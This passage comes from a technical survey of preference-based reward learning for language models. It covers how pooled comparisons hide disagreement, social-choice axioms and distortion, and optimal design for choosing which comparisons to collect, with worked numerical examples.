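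Replacing the logistic loss would not help. If every person valued A above B by 0.07, A would be better on average and would win 51.7% of the comparisons, just as it does in the divided population. The two populations cannot be distinguished using comparisons that do not record who made them. They could be distinguished if each annotator were identified and judged the pair several times, because in the divided population some people choose A 73% of the time and others 2%.

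### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but harms the students who need the money.

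Their main theorem is that the fitted rewards rank responses by *Borda count*, the average probability of winning against the other responses. They assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, a reward function that can assign any value to each response, and a small penalty on squared rewards that keeps the fitted rewards finite.

Without the penalty, the result follows because each response's expected number of wins under the fitted model equals its actual number, as in the section on the logistic loss. A response with a higher fitted reward has a better chance against every opponent, so it has more expected wins. Ranking responses by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

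*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins seven of the pairwise comparisons, blue six and green two. Red therefore has the highest Borda count, although three of the five people like blue best. A logistic fit to these comparisons scores red 0.31 higher than blue and predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when 60% prefer blue.

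Without green, blue would come first. Including green changes the winner even though green is nobody's favourite, so a designer can change which response gets the highest reward by adding weak responses to the comparison set.

Annotators can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three people who like blue best pretend to like red least, the counts become six for blue, five for red and four for green, and blue wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues use results from voting theory to show that annotators may have an incentive to misreport in this way.

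They also prove that least-squares regression on people's numerical utilities recovers the average utility, even with hidden context. In the opening example, it would correctly rank B first. But it is hard to get reliable numbers from people.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context affects how people judge the response.

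Win rates against different opponents contain enough information to learn such a distribution, even when the comparisons are anonymous. The table compares a response that everyone values at 0 with one that half of people value at 3 and the other half at −3. Everyone agrees on each opponent's value.

| Reward of the opponent | Wins of the response everyone values at 0 | Wins of the divisive response |
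|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 55% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 45% |

A single reward would be 0 for both responses, so it would predict the middle column for both. The divisive response's win rate hardly depends on the opponent, and a wide distribution of rewards can reproduce this pattern. But a response that people find hard to judge could produce the same pattern, so a wide distribution does not prove that people have different values.

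Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, which was collected under two sets of instructions. Raters were to prefer helpful and honest responses in one part of the data and responses that did not comply with harmful requests in the other. The distributional model detected this hidden context without labels showing which part a comparison came from, and its scores were uncertain for responses on which the two objectives conflict.

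Many *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request, exploit this conflict. Lowering a response's score when its distribution was wide greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred the jailbroken response. This deduction would also lower the score of a response on a contested subject that half of the users value highly.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Pooling can also produce preferences that no ranking fits, even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

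Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle with the same probabilities. Each response beats the next with probability 2/3, so each of the three log-odds is $\log 2$, and they sum to $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$. But for any reward function, the differences in reward between consecutive responses sum to zero around the cycle.

If each pair is compared equally often, the logistic loss is lowest when the three rewards are equal, so the fitted model predicts even odds for every pair. Its excess risk is 0.057 on each pair of different responses.

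Ranking the responses A, B, C would match the majority on two of the three pairs and predict 55.6% of judgements correctly. The tied rewards predict only 50%, and a predictor that scored each pair separately would reach 66.7%. But when the rewards are equal, the penalised objective keeps the policy at the reference policy. This seems reasonable for a population with no majority favourite, so a high excess risk alone is not evidence that the policy is bad.

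### A floor that larger networks cannot remove

The triangle-curl of Wills and colleagues, introduced in the first section, is the average squared sum of the log-odds around a random triple of responses. They prove in Theorem 7 that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If it is zero, the log-odds around every triple sum to zero. So if we pick any response $y_0$ and define the reward of each response as its log-odds against $y_0$, the log-odds of $y$ over $y'$ equal the reward of $y$ minus the reward of $y'$.

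Theorem 9 relates the triangle-curl to excess risk. Wills and colleagues set each response's reward to its average log-odds against a random opponent. The gaps between these rewards approximate the true log-odds with the smallest possible mean squared error, which is one third of the triangle-curl. Because the curvature of the logistic loss is at most one quarter, the excess risk on a pair is at most one eighth of the squared error in its gap. If the network can represent these rewards, multiplying the two factors gives the theorem's upper bound on excess risk, one twenty-fourth of the triangle-curl.

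To test this bound on the cycle, suppose the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently and uniformly from A, B and C. They differ with probability 2/3, so the lowest excess risk is $\tfrac23\times0.057=0.038$. Three random responses are all different with probability 2/9, so the triangle-curl is $\tfrac29(3\log2)^2=0.961$. The upper bound is therefore $0.961/24=0.040$, slightly above the true value.

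The lower bound in Theorem 9 needs an extra condition. If the true and the fitted preference probabilities all lie strictly between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{lowest excess risk}\;\ge\;\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\times\,\text{triangle-curl}.$$

For the cycle, $\delta$ can be anything below one third, which gives a floor of 0.018. The factor $\delta^2$ is conservative, because the curvature of the logistic loss is at least $\delta(1-\delta)$ over the permitted range. Using $\delta(1-\delta)$ instead raises the floor to 0.036.

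Theorem 11 applies both bounds to neural networks. The floor remains however large the network is, but the theorem covers only networks whose scores are clipped to a fixed range, because others can predict probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. It also requires the true probabilities to stay away from 0 and 1. If any preference probability is 0.99 or higher, $\delta$ is at most 0.01 and the guaranteed floor is less than 0.00002 times the triangle-curl, though the actual misfit may be much larger.

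Theorem 12 uses the calibration bound for the logistic loss to convert the upper bound into a limit on lost accuracy. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the limit for the cycle is $\sqrt{2\times0.040}=0.28$, while the tied rewards lose 0.11. Wills and colleagues suggest estimating the triangle-curl from data to test the Bradley–Terry model, but leave this to future work. Such an estimate would need enough judgements of all three pairs in each triple, which a dataset with one comparison per prompt does not contain.

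### Embedding loss and agreement cost

Dong and colleagues ask how the reward model's internal representation affects the misfit. The model's final layer computes the reward from a list of numbers, which they call the *embedding*, $\phi(x,y)$, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward.

Let $\bar p$ be the pooled preference probability for a pair, and let $\tilde p$ be its average over all pairs that look the same to the reward model. Dong and colleagues split the excess risk exactly into two parts:

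$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

The embedding loss comes from merging responses that people distinguish. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single reward can match, even after this merging.

In their example, the responses in the cycle have two binary features, with values (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. An embedding that contains only the first feature merges A with C. B loses to A two thirds of the time and beats C two thirds of the time, so it wins half of its comparisons with the merged pair. Equal rewards then fit all the visible preferences perfectly. With independent draws, the embedding loss is 0.038 and the agreement cost is zero. An embedding with both features separates all three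 responses and keeps the cycle visible, so the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.038.

Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound for each part and show that a finer embedding moves the two bounds in opposite directions. They conclude that both very small and very large representations can be suboptimal. But the total in the example is 0.038 with either embedding. A reward function need not use extra features, so with unlimited data and exact fitting, a finer embedding cannot raise the lowest achievable excess risk. Their theorem restricts the reward gaps to a range that depends on the embedding. Without this restriction, cycles give no reason to prefer a coarse embedding, which hides the cycle without making the reward a better description of what people want.

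They tested the decomposition on synthetic data and on three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). They converted the ratings and rankings into comparisons and represented the items with pretrained text encoders. In all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew. The total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They plotted these results as curves but gave no table of values.

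The changes in the two parts support the decomposition. The intermediate minimum is weaker evidence for the claimed tradeoff, because exact fitting would rule out such a minimum if each embedding refines the one before. The minimum may come from how the team fitted the scores or estimated the two parts. For DPO, they averaged the implicit rewards of a fixed policy within each group of merged responses instead of training a new policy at each dimension. Overfitting is a more familiar reason to limit a representation, but detecting it requires a test on fresh comparisons.

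Dong and colleagues also study a loop that alternates between fitting the reward model and shifting the response distribution towards high rewards. They prove that the loop can settle only when the reward is constant on the data, since any other reward would shift the distribution again. In a synthetic test, the total excess risk increased over ten rounds, so joint training does not reliably reduce the misfit.

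### Axioms for combining preferences

If no reward fits everyone, the designer has to decide what a good compromise is. *Social choice theory* is the study of voting and other collective decisions. Researchers in this field often start from *axioms*, which are conditions a fair rule should satisfy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two such axioms to reward learning.

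- *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
- *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards produce that ranking.

The Borda count satisfies the first axiom but not the second. In the colour example, the majorities agree with the ranking blue, red, green, but the Borda count puts red first.

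Some reasonable axioms conflict, so no list of axioms settles which rule to use. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) recounts Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. The theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking, where the collective order of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. With three or more options, the only such rules that also satisfy Pareto optimality make one person a dictator. The Borda count violates the condition on pairs, as adding green showed.

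A reward with limited capacity can violate even Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove this for linear rewards, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains their counterexample. Each response has two features. One group of annotators values the sum of the features, while the other wants the first feature as low as possible. Three responses have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the first group ranks them in this order and the second in reverse. If the first group makes up 70% of the annotators, the best linear reward is 0.58 times the first feature and ignores the second.

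Both groups prefer a new response with features (−0.001, 0.002) to the response with features (0, 0), because the new one has a higher sum and a lower first feature. But its fitted reward is lower. Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of each of the three responses, so that the fitted reward hardly changes. The comparison on which everyone agrees has little effect on the loss because the two responses are similar.

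Hollender and Kraiczy consider this failure most relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response could then be better according to every principle and still get a lower reward. Unanimous preferences are rare among many human annotators.

They also show that a more flexible reward does not necessarily solve the problem. Pareto optimality can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for one-hidden-layer networks with suitably bounded parameters and any fixed width of at least 2. The counterexample for polynomials of degree $k$ uses $k(k+1)+2$ responses, or 112 for degree 10. A reward that can give every response its own number avoids this problem when all pairs are equally common, because it then ranks responses by their Borda count.

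Their remedy changes the data instead of the loss. For linear rewards, they prove Pareto optimality in an idealised setting where the differences between compared responses have equal length and point equally often in every direction. For the logistic loss, symmetry gives a short explanation. If every group judges every comparison, the fitted weights point in the direction

$$w_1v_1+w_2v_2+\dots,$$

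where $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction that group $i$ prefers and $w_i$ is the group's share of the annotators. If every group prefers one response to another, each term contributes a positive amount to the reward difference, and so the sum is positive. In the counterexample, the weights become proportional to (0.19, 0.49), and the added response correctly gets a higher reward than the one at (0, 0).

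Majority consistency can still fail. Suppose 60% of annotators care only about the first feature and 40% only about the second. The fitted weights are then proportional to (0.6, 0.4). If one response is 1 higher on the first feature and 2 lower on the second, the majority prefers it, but its reward is lower. Dong and colleagues describe Hollender and Kraiczy's paper as restoring both axioms through a reweighted loss, but Hollender and Kraiczy claim only Pareto optimality. They present the result as a reason to study dataset design, since real pairs of texts are unlikely to differ equally in every direction.

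Ge and colleagues adapt a voting rule from social choice theory to satisfy both axioms when rewards are linear. The rule does not minimise a loss, so it is harder to fit into ordinary reward-model training.

### A defence based on single labels

Dong and colleagues also cite a defence of the standard method, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and others, 2025). If a single annotator labels each comparison, the standard method satisfies pairwise majority consistency. It also satisfies *Condorcet consistency*, which requires any response that beats every other by majority to rank first.

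Collecting one label per pair helps because the recorded majority on every pair is then unanimous. If the labels contain no cycle, some reward agrees with all of them, and the logistic loss can approach zero only if the reward scores every recorded winner above its loser. The Borda count no longer contradicts a majority, because a response that wins all its recorded comparisons also has the highest count.

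This protects the majority among the recorded labels, which can differ from the majority in the population. Suppose a different random person from the colour example labels each pair. The labels then put blue first with probability 0.36 and red first with probability 0.40, and they form a cycle with probability 0.24. So red is more likely to win than blue, even though the population's majorities favour blue.

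The argument also assumes that the reward model can fit each label separately. A real reward model learns from many similar prompts, and if it cannot separate them, it averages over the judgements of different people. The population's preference probabilities and the Borda count then matter again.

### The cost in average utility

Majority rules don't account for how much people care. *Distortion* measures the resulting loss as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a rule obtains. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies the idea to preference training when each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model.

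With two responses, one can calculate the distortion directly. If the majority in the opening example values A at 1 and B at 0, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 4, the average utility is 0.7 for A and 1.2 for B. Choosing A then gives a ratio of 1.2 to 0.7, or about 1.7. If the minority valued B at 10 instead, A would still win 51.2% of the comparisons, but the ratio would be 4.3.

Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and $M$, there is unlimited data, and the policy always gives the response that wins more comparisons. The distortion is then

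$$\frac{M/2}{\tanh(M/2)},$$

which is 2.1 for $M=4$ and 5.0 for $M=10$. In the worst case, a large majority barely prefers A. A person with a small preference $\epsilon$ for A chooses it with probability about $\tfrac12+\epsilon/4$. A person who values B at a large $M$ and A at 0 almost never chooses A, which lowers the pooled probability by as much as small preferences with a total of 2 would raise it. The policy therefore gives up $M$ units of utility to gain about 2.

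*Nash learning* from human feedback looks for a policy that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, rather than fitting a single reward. Hollender and Kraiczy note that its solution is the same as maximal lotteries, a voting rule from 1984. The table compares it with a greedy policy based on the logistic loss when neither method has a KL penalty.

| Example | Logistic reward | Nash learning | Highest average utility |
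|---|---|---|---|
| 70% prefer A by 1, 30% prefer B by 4 | A | A | B |
| Five people and three colours | Red | Blue | Unknown |
| Cycle with probabilities of 2/3 | Three-way tie | Each response one third of the time | Unknown |

Nash learning follows majorities where the Borda count does not, but with two responses it has the same distortion as the logistic loss. Choosing between the two responses at random would have a distortion of at most 2, because it obtains at least half of the better response's average utility. For $M=10$, the minimax choice would thus be to ignore a narrow majority and randomise. With more responses, the bound for uniform random choice grows in proportion to their number. The logistic loss can also lose more utility, since its ranking then depends on which pairs the designer compares.

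### Facts and whose preferences should count

Some of these disagreements are about facts that better data could settle. Researchers can measure how often real preferences form cycles by collecting repeated judgements of the same triples. They can check whether annotators contradict each other because of mistakes, which call for correcting the labels, or because they want different things. They can record who made each comparison and fit a separate reward for each group. Xiao and colleagues' defence depends partly on how many people label each comparison and whether the reward model can fit their labels separately.

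Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. In the opening example, a designer who knows all the preferences still has to choose between A, which most people prefer, and B, which has the higher average utility. The average is partly a matter of convention, because a gap of 4 in the Bradley–Terry model means that someone chooses very consistently, which may reflect careful reading instead of a strong interest in the outcome. Treating one person's gap of 4 as worth four other people's gaps of 1 is therefore a moral judgement, and comparisons alone cannot show that it is correct.

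The designer also chooses which annotators to ask. If the share who prefer A fell from 70% to 67%, B would win most comparisons and get the higher reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit rule for combining their preferences and does not represent society's preferences. It lists personalised models and MaxMin-RLHF among the methods that make the rule more explicit. Personalisation avoids some compromises by giving different users different answers, but a designer still needs a common rule when one person's answer affects others.

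## Choosing which comparisons to collect

A designer with a limited budget chooses which pairs to send to annotators. In decision theory, a comparison's value is how much it is expected to lower the risk of the final reward or policy, so a comparison that cannot change the decision has no value.

In the Bayesian example, response 1 has a known reward of 1, and response 3 has a posterior mean of 0.59 after winning its only comparison. If response 3 beats response 1 again, its posterior mean rises to exactly 1, so a greedy policy gains nothing by switching to it. If response 3 loses, the policy stays with response 1. One more label therefore adds nothing to the policy's expected reward, but two more add about 0.06, because response 3 has a 21% chance of winning both comparisons, which would raise its mean to about 1.3.

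Doing this calculation for a neural network would mean retraining it for every possible answer to every candidate question. Most methods instead look for the comparisons that provide the most information about the reward.

### The information in one comparison

As Liu and colleagues note, fitting a linear reward to comparisons is a logistic regression on feature differences. Let $x=\phi_1-\phi_0$ be the difference between the features of two responses, $\theta$ the reward weights and $p=\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$ the probability that people prefer the first response. If $y$ is 1 when the first response wins and 0 otherwise, the logistic loss has gradient $(p-y)\,x$ in $\theta$. Differentiating again gives

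$$p(1-p)\,xx^\top.$$

This matrix does not depend on $y$, so it is also the expected curvature, which is the Fisher information. The information in a dataset is the sum $\mathcal I=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^\top$, and with many comparisons the covariance of the maximum-likelihood weights is close to $\mathcal I^{-1}$.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when people are evenly split between two responses and 0.0475 when 95% prefer the same one. For the same feature difference, one evenly split comparison therefore provides about as much information as five of the lopsided ones. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, where the result reveals little about either player.

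The information a pair provides also depends on the feature difference, so the most informative pair is not always a tie. Suppose the reward has a single feature with weight 1. A pair that differs by 0.5 in this feature has $p=0.62$ and provides information of 0.06 about the weight. A difference of 2.4 gives $p=0.92$ and information of 0.44, the highest possible value. At a difference of 5, nearly everyone agrees and the information falls to 0.17. Two responses with identical features are always tied, and comparing them reveals nothing about the weight.

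### D-optimal design

With several features, a designer has to summarise the matrix $\mathcal I$ in one number. *D-optimal design* maximises the determinant of $\mathcal I$, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid around the estimated weights. *A-optimal design* minimises the average variance of the estimated weights, and *G-optimal design* minimises the largest variance of a prediction.

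Adding one comparison to the data changes the determinant by a simple factor:

$$\det\big(\mathcal I+p(1-p)\,xx^\top\big)=\det(\mathcal I)\,\big(1+p(1-p)\,x^\top\mathcal I^{-1}x\big).$$

The best next pair therefore has the highest value of $p(1-p)\,x^\top\mathcal I^{-1}x$, where $x^\top\mathcal I^{-1}x$ is the variance of the predicted reward gap. Zhu and colleagues (2023, Remark 3.7) suggest a similar rule, comparing the pair whose feature difference the data cover worst. Their rule leaves out $p(1-p)$ and maximises $x^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}x$, where $\Sigma$ is the matrix from their error bound.

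Suppose there are two weights, currently estimated at 0 and 1.39, and past comparisons provide information of 100 about the first and 1 about the second.

| Pair | Feature difference | Predicted $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Variance of the gap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.160 | 1 | 0.160 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | 0.985 | 0.015 | 9 | 0.136 |

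D-optimal design selects pair 2. *Entropy sampling*, which selects the pair whose predicted probability is closest to one half, would select pair 1, whose label would add almost no new information. The rule of Zhu and colleagues selects pair 3, although its outcome is nearly certain.

The same calculation applies to the earlier dataset, which has a thousand comparisons of response 1 with response 2 and only one of response 1 with response 3. At the true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, another comparison of responses 1 and 2 raises the determinant by 0.1%. Comparing responses 1 and 3 doubles it, and comparing responses 2 and 3 multiplies it by 2.27. Comparing response 3 with response 2 is more useful because their rewards are equal and the data already determine the gap between responses 1 and 2.

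In practice $p$ is unknown, so D-optimal methods use the current model's prediction. If an overconfident model predicts a gap of 5 where the true gap is 1, it understates $p(1-p)$ by a factor of about 30. Zhu and colleagues' rule avoids this error but can waste labels on obvious pairs.

A Bayesian designer can choose the comparison with the largest expected information gain, as *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) does for pairwise questions. If the posterior is approximately normal, the gain from one comparison is about half the logarithm of the factor by which it increases the determinant of the posterior precision matrix, so the Bayesian and D-optimal choices agree.

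### A design fixed in advance

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) choose all the questions before collecting any labels. Each question is a prompt with $K$ responses for an annotator to rank. Their algorithm, Dope, assigns each prompt a probability so as to maximise the determinant, then draws prompts at random with those probabilities. Finding the probabilities is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it efficiently.

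The algorithm omits $p(1-p)$ because the true rewards are unknown at this stage. The omission makes little difference under the paper's assumptions, which limit reward gaps to 2 and so keep $p(1-p)$ between 0.105 and 0.25. The paper also tests a more adaptive design and reports no benefit for pairs.

Their Theorem 1 extends the classical Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem from single items to lists. It shows that maximising the determinant also minimises the largest total variance of the predictions for any prompt, and that some optimal design uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ prompts, where $d$ is the number of features. With 36 features, 666 prompts are enough, however many are available.

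Uniform sampling can be much worse than the optimal design. Suppose 1,999 of 2,000 prompts give information about only one weight, and the last prompt gives information about another. Under uniform sampling, an average of one in 2,000 comparisons uses the last prompt, while under the optimal design half of them do.

For rankings, Mukherjee and colleagues bound the squared error of the predicted gaps on the worst prompt by a multiple of $K^6\big(d^2+d\log(1/\delta)\big)/n$. The dependence on $K$ may be loose, since their bound builds on the one Zhu and colleagues proved for full rankings.

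The experiments compared Dope with uniform sampling, two simpler designs and APO, an earlier method that greedily reduces the largest error. The loss was the number of wrongly ordered pairs per prompt, averaged over 100 runs. The table shows how many rankings Dope needed to match the lowest loss of the closest baselines.

| Data | Responses per prompt | Closest baselines | Dope | Rankings saved |
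|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 4 | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| Nectar | 5 | 500 | 150 | 70% |
| Anthropic dialogues | 2 | 1,000 | 300 | 70% |

Uniform sampling was among the closest baselines on the synthetic and Anthropic data, and APO was the closest on Nectar, a set of questions with answers from several language models.

Mukherjee and colleagues simulated all answers to the selected questions. For the two real datasets, they fitted a Plackett–Luce model to the existing preferences and drew new rankings from it, so the simulated answers followed the assumed model exactly. The reward was also linear in only 36 or 100 features, compared with thousands in a typical reward model. They leave reward models for language models to future work.

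### Choosing in rounds

Shen and colleagues apply D-optimal design to neural reward models. They treat the input to the network's last layer as the features. In each round, they select a batch of pairs, collect the labels and retrain the whole network. A *past-aware* version also counts the information from earlier rounds.

Finding the best batch exactly would mean checking far too many combinations. Shen and colleagues instead start with every candidate in the batch and keep the pairs whose removal would reduce the determinant fastest. The score of each pair is again $p(1-p)\,x^\top\mathcal I^{-1}x$, with $\mathcal I$ now computed from all the candidates. This shortcut can select near-duplicates, because two identical pairs get the same score.

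The experiments compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each round offered 20,000 candidate pairs from 500 prompts, and the rules selected between 125 and 1,000 of them. Existing reward models replaced human judges. The new reward model was tested on how well it ranked 500 responses per prompt and on the quality of the response it ranked first.

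Both versions of D-optimal design did better than the other rules and varied less between the five random seeds. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved them further. The results are learning curves, so they show an advantage for D-optimal design but don't give one overall number for the labels saved.

All the rules improved, entropy sampling most, when the candidates included *cross-prompt* comparisons, in which the labeller judges whether one response suits its prompt better than another response suits a different prompt. These comparisons also determine the constant that separates the rewards of different prompts, which ordinary comparisons cannot do. But a reward model can score any two responses, while a person may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good tax answer, so the experiment does not show that cross-prompt comparisons would save human labour.

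*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) also adapts the number of alternatives in each question to reduce the burden on respondents. It derives a lower bound on the Bayes risk of its estimates and tests the method in numerical simulations.

### Connectivity and margin

D-optimal design treats all the weights as equally important. Pukdee and colleagues instead ask how well the comparisons prepare a reward model for a particular test distribution. They define *connectivity* as

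$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\text{mean squared difference between the gaps of }f\text{ and }g\text{ on the compared pairs}}{\text{variance of }f-g\text{ over test responses to the same prompt}},$$

where $f$ and $g$ range over the reward functions that the model can represent. If $\lambda$ is small, some pair of reward functions looks nearly the same on the collected comparisons but differs on the test responses.

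For three responses with separate rewards and a uniform test distribution, $\lambda$ is 3 if all pairs are equally common. It is 1.5 if half the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2 and half are between responses 1 and 3. In the dataset where only one comparison in 1,001 involves response 3, $\lambda$ is 0.0045.

Theorem 6.7 bounds the mean squared error of the reward gaps on test pairs by $1/\lambda$ times a term that depends on the flexibility of the model and the number of comparisons. It assumes that the model can represent the true reward. Theorem 6.8 converts this into accuracy, which here means the share of test pairs that the fitted reward puts in the same order as the true reward. If $E$ is the bound on the squared error, then for every $k>0$

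$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;P\big(|\text{true gap}|\ge k\big)-\frac{E}{k^2}.$$

The fitted reward can reverse a pair only if its error on that pair is at least as large as the true gap, or *margin*. A reversed pair must therefore have a margin below $k$ or an error of at least $k$, and by Markov's inequality the probability of an error that large is at most $E/k^2$. If 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1 and $E=0.05$, accuracy is at least 85%. Halving the connectivity doubles $E$ and lowers this guarantee to 80%.

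Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors on synthetic data with 16 items. To test the effect of the margin, they replaced the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which made the smallest margin as large as possible. The evenly spaced rewards were much easier to learn from few comparisons, but the advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

They then kept the reward fixed and varied the losing responses from very bad to very good. Both extremes reduced connectivity. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing the losing responses to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide, and it requires knowing the true reward, which the designer is trying to learn.

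In a test on real data, they trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and measured accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs labeled by another reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity ($\times10^{-4}$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpful and harmless data) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
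| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP led to higher accuracy than the first two datasets despite its smaller margin, which is consistent with the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF led to slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. With only four datasets, the effect of connectivity is also hard to separate from other differences, such as the first two datasets' focus on safety.

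### Near-ties and wide margins

The advice to seek wide margins is meant for identifying the better response, whereas the formula $p(1-p)$, which favours near-ties, applies to estimating the reward gap. The next table shows, for a single pair, how many comparisons it takes to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1, and how many it takes for the majority of judgements to pick the better response with 95% probability.

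| True gap | Preference | Comparisons to estimate the gap | Comparisons to find the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 401 | About 1,080 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 509 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 2,213 | 1 |

When two options are nearly tied, it takes relatively few comparisons to measure the gap between them but many to determine which is better. Training a policy with the penalised objective requires knowing the size of the gaps, so a designer who plans to do this should collect many fairly even comparisons with varied features. If only the order matters, the designer can stop early on clear pairs and collect more comparisons for close ones.

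For a greedy policy, the closest pairs are often not worth the labels needed to rank them. If two responses differ in reward by 0.1, choosing the worse one loses only 0.1, and it would take more than a thousand labels to avoid that mistake reliably. The useful comparisons are those that could reveal a substantially better response, and how many there are depends on how uncertain the designer is about the alternatives.

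The true reward also determines the margins, so a designer cannot widen them by selecting easier pairs. The evenly spaced rewards in Pukdee and colleagues' experiment kept the same order but changed the target, so training on them would teach a policy different strengths of preference.

### Selection under a wrong preference model

All these designs assume that the fitted model can represent people's preferences. If it cannot, the closest fit depends on which pairs the designer collects, even with unlimited data.

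In the earlier example, a narrow majority prefers A to B, but the fitted reward ranks B first when all pairs are equally common. Entropy sampling would then keep selecting the pair A and B, because its predicted probability is closest to one half. Eventually that pair would dominate the data, and the fitted reward would rank A first.

If a designer samples comparisons at random from the prompts and responses that matter at deployment, the closest-fitting reward is the one that best matches people's preferences on those comparisons. A designer who uses active learning to choose comparisons could also keep a random sample for testing and check whether the chosen and random comparisons lead to different rewards.

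### Decisions under uncertainty

People's decisions, like their comparisons of finished responses, are evidence about what they value. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies *inverse decision theory*, the problem of inferring a person's loss function from observed decisions. The main example is a doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a possible heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of $c$, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of $1-c$.

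If a patient has a heart attack with probability $q$, treating has an expected loss of $c(1-q)$ and not treating has an expected loss of $(1-c)q$. The doctor should therefore treat when $q\ge c$. An observer of many decisions can find $c$ by looking for the probability at which the doctor starts to treat.

If every diagnosis were certain, $q$ would always be 0 or 1, and every doctor would treat the sick and send the healthy home, whatever the value of $c$. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm can reliably determine $c$ in this case, even after observing unlimited decisions.

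With uncertain diagnoses, suppose the probabilities $q$ have a density of at least $p_c$ on both sides of $c$. The chance that none of $m$ cases falls within $\epsilon$ above the threshold is at most $(1-p_c\epsilon)^m\le e^{-p_c\epsilon m}$, and the same holds below it. It follows that the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of $c$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$m\ge\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}.$$

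With $\epsilon=0.05$, 95% confidence and evenly spread probabilities ($p_c=1$), 74 decisions are enough. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, the number rises to 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

The result favours cases near the person's threshold, which need not be the most uncertain ones. A doctor who considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment has a threshold of $c=0.05$. This doctor treats every patient with a 50% risk, which shows only that $c$ is at most 0.5. Decisions about patients with a risk of about 5% reveal more about $c$.

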